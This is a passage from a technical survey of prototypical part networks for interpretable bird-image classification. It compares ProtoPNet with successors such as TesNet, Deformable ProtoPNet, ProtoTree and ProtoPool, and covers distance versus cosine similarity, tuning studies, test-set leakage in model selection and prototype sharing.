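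Cropping also affects the comparison with other methods. RA-CNN reached 85.3 per cent on the birds without using boxes. The combined ProtoPNets reached 84.8 per cent on cropped images but only 80.8 on uncropped ones, which is 4.5 points below RA-CNN under the same conditions. One reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper described RA-CNN as performing slightly better, which is fair only when comparing it with the ProtoPNets' result on cropped images. A network that uses class activation maps for its explanations reached 70.5 per cent with boxes and 63.0 without, well below the combined ProtoPNets in both cases.

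The explanations probably benefit from cropping too. A prototype cannot represent sky or water that the crop has removed, so the scoring sheets for cropped birds should show fewer irrelevant prototypes than those for whole scenes. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* used uncropped images of birds to show that its prototypes could locate parts without cropping.

### The test set during training

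Careful researchers divide their images into training, validation and test sets. The network learns from the training set, and the researcher uses the validation set to make decisions such as when to stop training. The researcher leaves the test set untouched until the end, so that it measures performance on images that influenced neither the network nor those decisions. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* objects that ProtoPNet's public code has no validation set. The training loop saves the network twice in an epoch, before and after projection, and stores the test accuracy with each copy. It also logs a message when that accuracy exceeds 70 per cent.

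The paper concludes that test accuracy influenced the training, including when to stop. The lines of code it describes only record the accuracy and do not change the weights, so the influence would come from a person choosing the saved network with the highest recorded accuracy. That choice makes the reported accuracy too high. If twenty saved networks were equally good and their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would look almost 0.6 points better than it is.

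An error of that size matters for the near-tie with DenseNet-121 and for comparisons with other people's published results. It is too small to explain the gaps of about three points with VGG-19 or the ResNets, and it would largely cancel out if Chen and colleagues picked their baselines in the same way. They chose the depth *D* by cross-validation, so not every decision depended on the test set. The public code for the successors that the paper examined has no validation set either, partly because some of it builds on ProtoPNet's code, so ranking these networks by accuracy has the same weakness.

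*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* holds out a tenth of the training images for validation. This leaves about 27 photographs per species for training instead of 30, which is a drawback with such a small data set.

The paper also reports that its own runs of the public code came close to the original accuracies but did not reach them, and that other users had the same trouble. Wang and colleagues' ProtoPNets with VGG-19 and ResNet-34 were within 0.6 points of the 2019 accuracies. Their baselines were slightly lower too, so ProtoPNet was again 2.9 points ahead with VGG-19 and 3.6 points behind with ResNet-34.

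### Explanations without a test

Chen and colleagues did not measure the quality of ProtoPNet's explanations. One reviewer of their submission found the interpretation results "a bit weak", because only one figure compared them with those of related methods, using a single example. Another asked whether the regions that attention models highlight might be equally good.

Chen and colleagues said they left this out because the method that researchers had begun to use required a large data set with detailed labels suited to the task. The method scores the interpretability of a network's units by how well the regions they respond to overlap with labelled concepts. The existing collection covered scenes and everyday objects and might not contain the concepts that a bird classifier detects. CUB-200-2011 does have labels for 15 body parts, such as the beak, nape and tail, and later researchers used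 them to calculate the consistency score. This score counts a prototype as consistent if the region it marks contains the same body part in at least 80 per cent of the photographs of its species.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that only 24.9 per cent of the prototypes of a DenseNet-121 ProtoPNet were consistent, compared with 63.1 per cent for TesNet with the same backbone. The printed examples of neighbouring patches suggest much more consistency than this. However, the score is crude, because it uses a window of 72 by 72 pixels around the match whatever the network's receptive field, and its 80 per cent threshold is arbitrary. A prototype that responds to a branch can also pass as consistent if the bird's legs always fall inside the window.

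Chen and colleagues also did not test the explanations on people, although Rudin had co-written the Bayesian Case Model, whose prototypes had been tested on recipes with 24 participants. The scoring formula shows that ProtoPNet uses its explanations when it classifies, but finding out whether people understand them or decide better with them requires an experiment. In June 2018, Chen and colleagues suggested that such networks could be more useful than earlier approaches in high-stakes applications and in training people to identify objects. Testing the second suggestion would have required comparing how well people identify birds after practising with and without the scoring sheets. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* cites later studies that found networks of this family to be of limited use in improving human performance.

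## From squared distance to cosine similarity, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 and 2022, two successors to ProtoPNet improved on its accuracy on bird images by four to five percentage points on average. Both added loss terms and stopped comparing patches with prototypes by distance alone. According to later experiments, most of the gains came from the new way of comparing them.

### Direction without length

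The cosine similarity of a latent patch $z$ and a prototype $p$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{z \cdot p}{\|z\|_2\,\|p\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so only their directions count. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. ProtoPNet's score, the logarithm of an inverted squared distance, reaches about 9.2 for an exact match.

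The two measures can disagree about which patch is the better match. Take the prototype (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and two patches.

| Patch | Length | Squared distance | ProtoPNet's score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.08 | 2.60 | 0.96 |

If one patch has the same mix of features as the prototype at half the strength, and another is as strong as the prototype but has a different mix, ProtoPNet's score can favour the second patch, while cosine similarity favours the first. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a patch's vector, which helps if the length mostly reflects lighting or contrast but discards evidence if it shows how clearly a feature is present.

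For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the measures are closely related, because squaring out the distance gives

$$\|a-b\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

On unit-length vectors, squared distance and cosine similarity rank patches in the same order. Replacing ProtoPNet's score with cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length and makes the score a linear, rather than logarithmic, function of the squared distance between the normalized vectors.

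Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* that distance distinguishes points poorly in a space with many dimensions, because all points are far from one another. In ProtoPNet, the score is also nearly flat at large distances, so distant prototypes receive almost no cross-entropy gradient. Cosine similarity changes fastest with angle at 90 degrees, so a prototype that starts at right angles to every patch still receives a strong gradient. This is probably part of why networks with cosine similarity are easier to train.

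### TesNet: prototypes at right angles

*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TesNet. The group worked at Beijing Jiaotong University and is separate from the one that developed ST-ProtoPNet. TesNet keeps ProtoPNet's three training stages and ten prototypes per species, but holds the prototypes at unit length during stage one.

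TesNet's stage-one objective has two new terms. The orthonormality loss discourages prototypes of the same species from duplicating one another:

$$L_{orth} = \sum_{c} \|B_c B_c^T - I\|_F^2$$

The rows of $B_c$ are the prototypes of species $c$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of $B_c B_c^T$ is the dot product of two prototypes, so the loss is zero when all ten prototypes have unit length and are at right angles to each other. A pair of unit-length prototypes with a dot product of 0.6 adds $2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$ to the loss.

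The subspace separation loss acts between species. The ten prototypes of a species span a ten-dimensional subspace, and the loss pushes the subspaces of every pair of species apart:

$$L_{ss} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sum_{c_1 < c_2} \|B_{c_1}^T B_{c_1} - B_{c_2}^T B_{c_2}\|_F$$

The matrix $B_c^T B_c$ projects any vector onto the subspace of species $c$, and two such matrices differ most when their subspaces are at right angles. The latent vectors have 128 dimensions with VGG backbones and 64 with the others, so at most 12 or 6 subspaces, respectively, can all be at right angles to one another. With 200 species the subspaces must overlap, and the loss can only spread them out.

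TesNet uses cosine similarity in its cluster and separation costs but not in its score, although it is often described as a cosine network. The score is the largest dot product between a prototype and any patch, without normalizing the patches. In the example above, the first patch would score 0.50 and the second 0.96, so the second patch scores higher, as it does in ProtoPNet. TesNet's scores are also unbounded. One printed sheet, for a European goldfinch, has a top score of 5.792.

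Wang and colleagues tested TesNet on cropped bird images with six backbones, adding its terms one at a time. The means over the backbones show how much each addition contributed.

| Network | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain network without prototypes | 79.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 78.7 |
| TesNet without the two new losses | 81.2 |
| TesNet with the orthonormality loss | 81.4 |
| Full TesNet | 82.9 |

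TesNet was 4.2 points more accurate than ProtoPNet, and 2.5 points of that gain came before either new loss was added. The orthonormality loss raised accuracy very little on average, but lowered it by 1.3 points with ResNet-152. On cars, it lowered accuracy with three of the six backbones (Wang et al., 2021).

The loss is meant to make explanations clearer, though, and accuracy is a poor test of that. For the same goldfinch photograph, ProtoPNet's three most influential prototypes all showed a wing, while TesNet's showed a wing, a head and brown plumage. This is a single example, but it illustrates the duplication that the loss penalises.

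### Deformable ProtoPNet: parts that move

*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2022) fully replaced squared distance with cosine similarity. Each prototype has several parts, arranged in a 2×2 or 3×3 grid, and the parts can shift position to suit the bird's pose. A few convolutional layers predict the shifts from the feature map.

For a prototype with $\rho$ parts, every part and every latent patch must have length $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. The whole prototype then has length 1, and the dot products of its parts with their matched patches add up to the cosine of the angle between the prototype and those patches. A prototype's score therefore can't exceed 1. In the printed sheet for a vermilion flycatcher, two prototypes score 0.964 and 0.969, and the species' total is 7.531 points.

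Fixing the length of the vectors causes two problems. First, a shifted part usually lands between cells, and the standard way of blending neighbouring vectors gives a shorter vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen instead average the squares and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71), with length 1. Second, an all-zero vector has no direction. They add a channel with the value 0.00001 to every vector, so that an empty patch has its own direction. A nearly empty patch is still scaled up to full length, even though its direction may be mostly noise.

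They add two terms to the training objective:

- **Angular margin.** During training, the network reduces the angle between an image and every prototype of a wrong species by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, before it computes the cross-entropy. At 60 degrees, this raises a wrong prototype's similarity from 0.50 to 0.58. To lower the loss, training has to push the wrong prototypes further away than correct classification alone requires.
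- **Orthogonality loss.** This works like TesNet's orthonormality loss but covers every part of every prototype in a class, which makes 40 vectors for ten 2×2 prototypes. Without it, the parts of one prototype often duplicated each other.

On uncropped bird photographs, Deformable ProtoPNet with 2×2 prototypes was 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNets that Donnelly, Barnett and Chen retrained on the same photographs. The average gain across seven backbones was 4.9 points, and the network also beat the plain backbone every time. A version whose prototype parts could not move gained the same 4.9 points on average. Movement clearly helped only the 3×3 prototypes on VGG backbones, where it added four to six points.

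The two loss terms had little effect either. With ResNet-50, accuracy was 86.1 per cent without either term, 86.4 per cent for the full network and 81.1 per cent for ProtoPNet. Most of the gain must come from what the two versions share, chiefly cosine similarity and multi-part prototypes. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen also saw that some parts the network scored as similar did not match in meaning.

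### The cost terms, projection and the theorem

With cosine similarity, the cluster cost becomes the negative of the largest cosine between an image's patches and its own species' prototypes, and the separation cost becomes the largest cosine between its patches and the prototypes of other species. Both costs lie between −1 and 1 for any image, whereas squared distances can be far larger. A prototype can be pushed no further from a patch than the opposite point on the sphere. The original weights on the two costs, 0.8 and 0.08, therefore have a different effect. TesNet kept them, while Donnelly, Barnett and Chen used 0.1 and 0.01.

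Deformable ProtoPNet projects each prototype onto the same-species patch at the smallest angle to it. TesNet instead picks the patch with the largest dot product, which favours long vectors. In the two-patch example, TesNet would project the prototype onto (0.6, 0.8) and Deformable ProtoPNet onto (0.4, 0.3).

Far more prototypes of a species are projected onto the same patch under cosine similarity than under squared distance. In the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett and colleagues counted the distinct prototypes that remained in their most accurate networks on uncropped birds. With DenseNet-161, 28.9 per cent remained with cosine similarity and 64.8 per cent with squared distance. One contributing cause is that two prototypes that differ only in length can have different nearest patches under squared distance but have the same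 one under cosine similarity.

Identical prototypes have identical scores, so a reader can merge their rows in the scoring sheet and add their weights without changing any logit. After merging, a species that started with ten prototypes has about three. Earlier papers reported the starting number, which overstated how many distinct prototypes their networks had.

Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection (Theorem 2.1) does not carry over, because its proof bounds changes in the logarithmic score. A bound for cosine similarity is easier to derive. If projection turns a unit-length prototype by an angle $\alpha$, the prototype moves a distance of $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. Its dot product with any unit-length patch, and therefore its largest dot product over all the patches, can change by at most that distance.

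If each species has ten prototypes, the last-layer weights are 1 and 0, and projection turns each prototype by at most 5 degrees, then each logit changes by at most 10 × 0.087 = 0.87. A lead of 1.75 therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same. Such a lead is realistic because logits can be as high as 10, and the required lead shrinks to zero as the turns get smaller. The original theorem requires a lead of at least 13.9, however little the prototypes move.

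Cosine similarity changes by at most 1 per unit of distance on the sphere, while ProtoPNet's score can change at a rate of 100 per unit of distance very close to a prototype. The bound on the score change from projection still depends on each prototype turning only slightly, which the cluster cost doesn't ensure.

### ProtoPNeXt: tuning the original network

By 2024, researchers had claimed higher accuracy than ProtoPNet for many successor networks. Each network had its own training settings, and few researchers had tuned the older networks as carefully as their own. In *This Looks Better than That*, Frank Willard, Luke Moffett and colleagues at Duke University asked whether the gains came from better methods or better tuning.

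ProtoPNeXt is a software framework that splits every prototypical part network into three exchangeable modules: the layers that produce the feature map, the prototype layer, and the part that turns scores into classes. Its developers then compared three prototype layers: the original with squared distance, the original with cosine similarity, and a slightly simplified deformable layer with cosine similarity.

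Each comparison used Bayesian optimisation, which trains a network with some settings, fits a fast statistical model of how the settings affect accuracy, and uses that model to choose the next settings to try. The search covered the learning rate, the weights of the loss terms, the number of add-on layers and channels, and between 1 and 16 prototypes per species. Every search ran for 12 GPU-days, or three days on four GPUs.

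The researchers set aside a tenth of the training photographs for validation, which addresses the criticism in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that earlier work monitored training on the test set. They also changed the stopping rule, because projection can lower accuracy early in training. A run ended only after three consecutive projections with no improvement in accuracy, measured both before and after projection.

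Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than squared distance with all six backbones. The first settings tried with it beat the best squared-distance network found in the whole search. Accuracy levelled off on every backbone within 100 GPU-hours, about a third of the budget. More of the cosine runs also reached high accuracy, whereas the squared-distance version is sensitive to its settings and works well only in a small region of them.

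The next table compares the tuned cosine network, which uses the original rigid prototypes, to the figures published in 2022. All values are percentages on uncropped bird images. The DenseNet and VGG headings are swapped in the main accuracy table of *This Looks Better than That*, so the figures here follow that paper's second table.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet, retrained in 2022 | Deformable ProtoPNet, 2×2 | Tuned cosine ProtoPNet, best on test set | Tuned cosine ProtoPNet, best on validation set |
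|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| VGG-19 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Willard and colleagues claim the best published accuracy with two of the six backbones, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The claim holds for ResNet-50. For DenseNet-161, they compare their 80.9 per cent with the 80.8 per cent of Deformable ProtoPNet without movable parts, but the version with movable parts had already reached 81.2 per cent. On average, the tuned cosine network achieves about 84 per cent of Deformable ProtoPNet's gain over ProtoPNet when networks are selected by test accuracy, and 67 per cent when they are selected by validation accuracy.

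The true figure probably lies between those two. Selecting the best of many runs on the test set overstates the result, while the validation column is at a disadvantage against published figures obtained without a validation set. Either way, a change of similarity measure and a few days of tuning explain most of a gain that had seemed to require movable parts, a margin and an orthogonality loss.

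### Five networks under both measures

Moffett and colleagues repeated the comparison on five designs in their follow-up study, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026. They ran the same kind of search twice for each design, once with each measure. The accuracies below are for uncropped bird images and come from the networks that did best on the validation set. ProtoTree replaces the last layer with a decision tree.

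| Network | DenseNet-161: squared distance | Cosine | ResNet-50: squared distance | Cosine | VGG-19: squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2 | 78.6 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| TesNet | 74.0 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.5 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 64.8 | 74.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 50.0 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 86.1 | 46.5 | 73.4 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 | 64.2 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 12.4 | 57.0 |

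Cosine similarity is more accurate in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is TesNet with ResNet-50, where squared distance is ahead by about six photographs. With cosine similarity, the four networks other than ProtoTree are within 1.7 points of each other on any one backbone, and within 0.4 points on ResNet-50. With squared distance, the same four differ by 10 to more than 26 points. When the networks all use cosine similarity and have the same tuning budget, their added designs barely affect accuracy.

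The low figures reflect how hard the squared-distance networks are to tune, not the best accuracy they can reach. ProtoTree, which uses squared distance, reached 82.2 per cent with the same ResNet-50, almost nine points above the search's result. Moffett and colleagues say that these networks are not fully optimised. They also used training epochs a tenth as long as the original ProtoPNet's, and they think the longer schedule probably helped the squared-distance version in the past. The search could lengthen the schedule, which reduces this disadvantage but may not remove it.

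Moffett and colleagues' results on other data are more mixed. On Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, a longer search brought the original squared-distance ProtoPNet within 0.5 to 1.3 points of the cosine version, though it used many more prototypes. On Stanford Cars, the tuned cosine ProtoPNet reached 84.5 per cent with DenseNet-161, against published figures of 92.6 for TesNet and 92.7 for ST-ProtoPNet. Part of that gap may come from known labelling errors in the public copy of the data set, which they had to use because the original is no longer available. Until someone repeats the test on clean data, the claim that cosine similarity is almost all one needs rests on the results for birds and dogs.

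To separate the two changes that cosine similarity makes, the study also tested a third version of ProtoPNet that scaled the vectors to unit length but kept the squared distance and the logarithm.

| Data and backbone | Squared distance | Squared distance, unit length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 73.4 |
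| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 81.5 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

Except for VGG-19 on birds, ignoring vector length accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement, and replacing the logarithm with a linear function accounts for the rest.

Moffett and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is dimensional collapse, in which the channels of the feature map become so correlated that the network effectively uses only a few dimensions. They found it in all the networks, but it was strongest in those that used squared distance, where a few directions held nearly all the information useful for classification.

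Their other explanation is weaker. At the first projection, they divided each network's typical similarity to own-species prototypes by its similarity to prototypes of other species. The ratio was close to 1 with cosine similarity and often between 0.5 and 0.7 with squared distance, which they read as better-separated clusters with cosine similarity. But the two measures have different scales. A sigmoid layer outputs latent vectors with only positive entries, and two random vectors of this kind have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Both the numerator and the denominator then lie between 0.75 and 1, so the ratio can hardly be far from 1. Their search over learning rates and channel numbers doesn't remove this effect.

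Most of the people behind these studies were assessing their own line of work. Cynthia Rudin and Alina Barnett co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, and Barnett and Jon Donnelly co-wrote Deformable ProtoPNet. The conclusion makes the 2019 network look better, and makes the group's own 2022 successor and other groups' designs look weaker. TesNet's ablation independently supports the conclusion, since more than half of TesNet's gain also appeared before its new losses were added. No outside group has repeated the full search, though the public code makes that feasible.

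### Tuning for prototype quality

Accuracy alone is an odd target for a network whose purpose is to explain itself. Willard and colleagues therefore ran a second search that maximised accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, the average of the consistency score and two other measures, all between 0 and 1:

- Stability measures how little a prototype's response changes when random noise is added to the photograph.
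- Sparsity rewards having few distinct prototypes. For single-cell prototypes, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes, so 200 species with 2,000 prototypes score 0.1.

With rigid prototypes, the score rose by 13 to 14 points out of 100 on each of the three reported backbones, while accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The ResNet-50 network kept 86.2 per cent accuracy with only 253 prototypes for all 200 species.

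The rise in the score may have little to do with how recognisable the prototypes are. Going from 800 prototypes to 253 raises sparsity from 0.25 to 0.79, which alone adds 18 points to the average. Moffett and colleagues later confirmed that sparsity varies most between networks of similar accuracy. A network with 253 prototypes explains most species by a single part, so its scoring sheet is short enough to read but gives a reader very little to check. Willard and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights for the three measures may not suit every task.

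Participants in the 2026 study also judged which prototypes looked more similar to their matches, and they chose those from cosine networks by three to two. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of this family of networks, calls cosine similarity an unreliable metric. Cosine similarity still doesn't show whether colour or shape produced a score.

### HyperPG: a distribution in place of a point

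The overview by Li, Rudolf and colleagues, last revised in January 2026, lists 14 networks. Seven use Euclidean distance, four use cosine similarity, two use Gaussian distributions, and TesNet has its own category. Li and Rudolf work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and are not part of the Duke group. Their team tested several kinds of prototype on birds, cars and flowers and concluded that the different formulations are effective, a milder judgment than the Duke group's.

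A Gaussian prototype stores a mean and a spread. Its score is the probability density of the patch under that distribution, so a wider spread makes the score less sensitive to variation. Li, Rudolf and colleagues apply this idea to directions in HyperPG, which they also present in a workshop paper titled *HyperPG*. Each prototype has an anchor vector, a mean similarity $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The network computes the cosine between the patch and the anchor, and the score is the density at that value of a Gaussian with these parameters, cut off at −1 and 1 and rescaled.

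If $\mu$ is 1, the score peaks at the anchor, much as with plain cosine similarity. If $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the score peaks on a ring around the anchor, at an angle of about 37 degrees. A patch on the ring scores 4.08, compared with 0.55 for a patch that points exactly along the anchor. Li, Rudolf and colleagues consider the rings an advantage, because an ordinary network would need an unlimited number of prototypes to cover a ring.

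The rings are awkward for explanations of the form "this looks like that". Patches on opposite sides of a ring are 74 degrees apart and can score equally high, so no single training patch represents the prototype. Projecting the anchor onto a patch would display something the network scores low. The score also grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, whereas cosine similarity is bounded.

### Where accuracy stands

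On uncropped birds, the best single networks in the 2026 comparison had a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of wild species. When networks were selected by test accuracy, ST-ProtoPNet reached 87.4 per cent with cosine similarity, the original ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet 87.0, and TesNet 86.9. Five Deformable ProtoPNets added together had reached 87.8 in 2022, and Jia and colleagues' AMP reached 88.4 on images with four times as many pixels.

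The choice of backbone affects accuracy far more than the choice among these designs. The original ProtoPNet with cosine similarity is about eight percentage points more accurate on a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist than on a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet.

The loss of accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured against plain networks in 2019 also seems to have disappeared, since Deformable ProtoPNet matched or beat the plain network on every backbone. However, the plain networks in that comparison did not get 12 GPU-days of tuning, the same flaw that ProtoPNeXt exposed in the other comparisons.

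## Shared prototypes and other ways to tie them to images, 2020 to 2026

Each of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes belongs to a single species, even though many species share a yellow breast or a black cap. Each also equals one patch of one photograph, so the reader has to guess what the network matched. From 2020, several groups let species share prototypes or changed how they tied prototypes to images. Sharing did not become the norm, and in the Karlsruhe overview of 14 networks, Li and colleagues list ten whose prototypes each belong to a single class, three with shared prototypes and one that merges them after training.

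### ProtoPShare: merging after training

*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) starts from a case in which ProtoPNet learns separate eye prototypes for Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow. The training loss pushes prototypes of different species apart, so two that show the same thing can end up far from each other in latent space. ProtoPShare merges such prototypes step by step in a fully trained ProtoPNet.

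1. Compute the similarity of every pair of prototypes.
2. Select the most similar pairs, so that each step merges 5 to 15 per cent of the prototypes.
3. In each pair, delete one prototype and add its last-layer weights to those of the other, which now serves both species.
4. Fit the last layer for 25 iterations.

The similarity depends on the scores that two prototypes $p$ and $\tilde p$ give to the training images, not on where the vectors lie:

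$$d_{DD}(p,\tilde p) = \frac{1}{\sum_{x}\left(g_p(x) - g_{\tilde p}(x)\right)^2}$$

Here $g_p(x)$ is the similarity score of prototype $p$ on image $x$. If one prototype scores 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on three photographs and another scores 3.8, 1.2 and 0.5, the squared differences add up to 0.08 and the similarity between the two prototypes is 1/0.08 = 12.5, however far apart their vectors are. In one case, the procedure merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into one, and all 18 showed a belly brighter than the wings.

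The formula ignores where in the image each prototype matched, so a beak prototype and a tail prototype that score high on the same photographs count as similar. Rymarczyk and colleagues had 57 people each make five comparisons between a pair chosen by this formula and a pair chosen by latent distance. Of the 285 answers, 195 named the formula's pair as more consistent, 61 named the other, and 29 were undecided. This shows that scores are a better guide to similarity than latent distance, but latent distance is a weak baseline after training has pushed similar prototypes apart.

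Rymarczyk and colleagues also adapted Chen and colleagues' projection theorem to cover merging. Their version guarantees that the prediction stays the same if, among other conditions, the merged prototypes lie close together in latent space. The method's main claimed advantage is that it can merge prototypes that lie far apart. The theorem doesn't cover those merges, so their effect on accuracy has to be measured experimentally.

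The accuracies below are percentages on CUB-200-2011. The last column repeats the 2019 results for the full set of prototypes.

| Backbone | Prototypes left | ProtoPNet trained with that number | ProtoPShare | ProtoPNet with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 46.2 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

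Merging prototypes gives accuracy two to six points higher than training with few prototypes from the start, excluding DenseNet-121, where the small ProtoPNet seems to have failed to train. Accuracy is still 3.6 to 5.5 points lower than with 2,000 prototypes. Merging does less damage than ProtoPNet's pruning, which could remove at most 30 per cent of the prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues inspected the pruned prototypes and judged that around 30 per cent of them showed significant parts of the bird instead of background.

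After each merge, fitting only the last layer worked best with all four backbones. Adjusting the prototypes or the convolutional layers as well lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points. Fitting only the last layer also keeps every surviving prototype identical to a real patch. After merging, however, the patch no longer has to come from the right species, as ProtoPNet requires, so a row on the scoring sheet for Lincoln's sparrow may show the eye of a Henslow's sparrow.

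### ProtoTree: projection without a class

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced ProtoPNet's scoring sheet with a binary decision tree called ProtoTree. Each internal node holds one prototype. If the image's nearest patch lies at distance $d$ from that prototype, the node sends the image to the right with probability $e^{-d}$ and to the left with probability $1 - e^{-d}$. The leaves hold class probabilities.

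A node's prototype doesn't belong to any species, because it divides all the species that reach the node. Projection therefore searches the whole training set for the nearest patch, which means about 290,000 candidates for the roughly 6,000 bird photographs. The patch shows a feature, such as a red chest, whose absence counts as much as its presence. In one tree, a prototype showing a green leaf separates the grey catbird from the black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water.

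ProtoPNet projects its prototypes every ten epochs, but ProtoTree does so only once, after training. On birds, its 202 prototypes were by then an average of 0.002 from their nearest patches, and projection changed accuracy only from 82.19 to 82.20 per cent. They were so close because of the routing formula. To send an image right with a probability of 0.9, a node needs a patch within a distance of 0.105, and for 0.99 it needs one within 0.01. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore pulls a prototype almost onto a real patch, whereas ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls only the nearest prototype of a species.

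ProtoTree reached an accuracy of 82.2 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for ProtoPNet, but it used a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the tree itself improves accuracy.

### ProtoPool: learning which species share what

ProtoPShare has to train a complete ProtoPNet before it can merge prototypes. A year later, the same group introduced ProtoPool, which trains a small shared set from the beginning (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*). It has 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species, and each species has up to ten slots to fill from this shared set.

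Choosing a prototype for a slot is a discrete decision, which gradient descent can't make directly. ProtoPool gives each slot a list of numbers $q^1, \dots, q^M$, one per prototype in the pool, and turns them into shares with the Gumbel-Softmax formula:

$$y^i = \frac{\exp\left((q^i+\eta_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left((q^m+\eta_m)/\tau\right)}$$

The $\eta$ terms are random noise, which varies the prototypes each slot favours, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Without noise, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$. The largest share rises to 0.87 at $\tau = 0.5$ and above 0.9999 at $\tau = 0.1$. Each slot starts with a share of about 0.5 per cent for every prototype and ends with a share of nearly 100 per cent for one. A slot's score is the average of the prototypes' similarity scores, weighted by the shares. The last layer starts with weights of 1 between a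 species and its own slots and 0 elsewhere, and an extra loss term discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of one species.

ProtoPool also changes the score by subtracting the activation map's average from its largest value, which ProtoPNet uses alone. The toy activation map with similarities of 4.61, 1.42, 1.42 and 1.61 has an average of 2.27, so its score falls from 4.61 to 2.35. If all four similarities were 4.61, the score would be 0. The subtraction steers prototypes away from sky and water, which fill many cells at once, and gives every cell a gradient. It also lowers the score for plumage that covers most of a bird.

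A prototype can be projected onto a patch from any species that uses it. If every species fills its ten slots, a prototype is used by about ten species on average and has about 15,000 candidate patches.

| Network | Prototypes | ResNet-34 (%) | Prototypes | ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3 | 202 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 | 1,000 | 73.6 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 1,655 | 79.5 | 1,734 | 78.6 |
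| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7 | 2,000 | 82.8 |

Combining five ProtoPool networks gave the highest accuracy on birds, at 87.6 per cent, compared with 86.2 for five TesNet networks. Among single networks, TesNet was 2.4 points ahead of ProtoPool with one backbone and 1.3 with the other, according to the table published by Rymarczyk and colleagues. Their statement that ProtoPool has the highest accuracy, even against networks with far more prototypes, is therefore true for combinations of five networks but not for single ones. With the backbone that ProtoTree used, a single ProtoPool reached 85.5 per cent.

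Later tuning weakened the case for sharing prototypes to keep their number low. The cosine ProtoPNet that Willard and colleagues tuned for prototype quality used only 253 unshared prototypes. However, ProtoPool can still offer up to ten parts per species, while that network has just one for most species.

People may also find shared prototypes harder to follow. Rymarczyk and colleagues concluded from a user study that ProtoPool's prototypes capture more salient features than those of competing methods. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study in which reusing prototypes across classes made ProtoPool significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet. Both findings can be true, because a patch can show a clear feature and still confuse a reader when it comes from a bird of another species.

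### ProtoConcepts: one prototype, many patches

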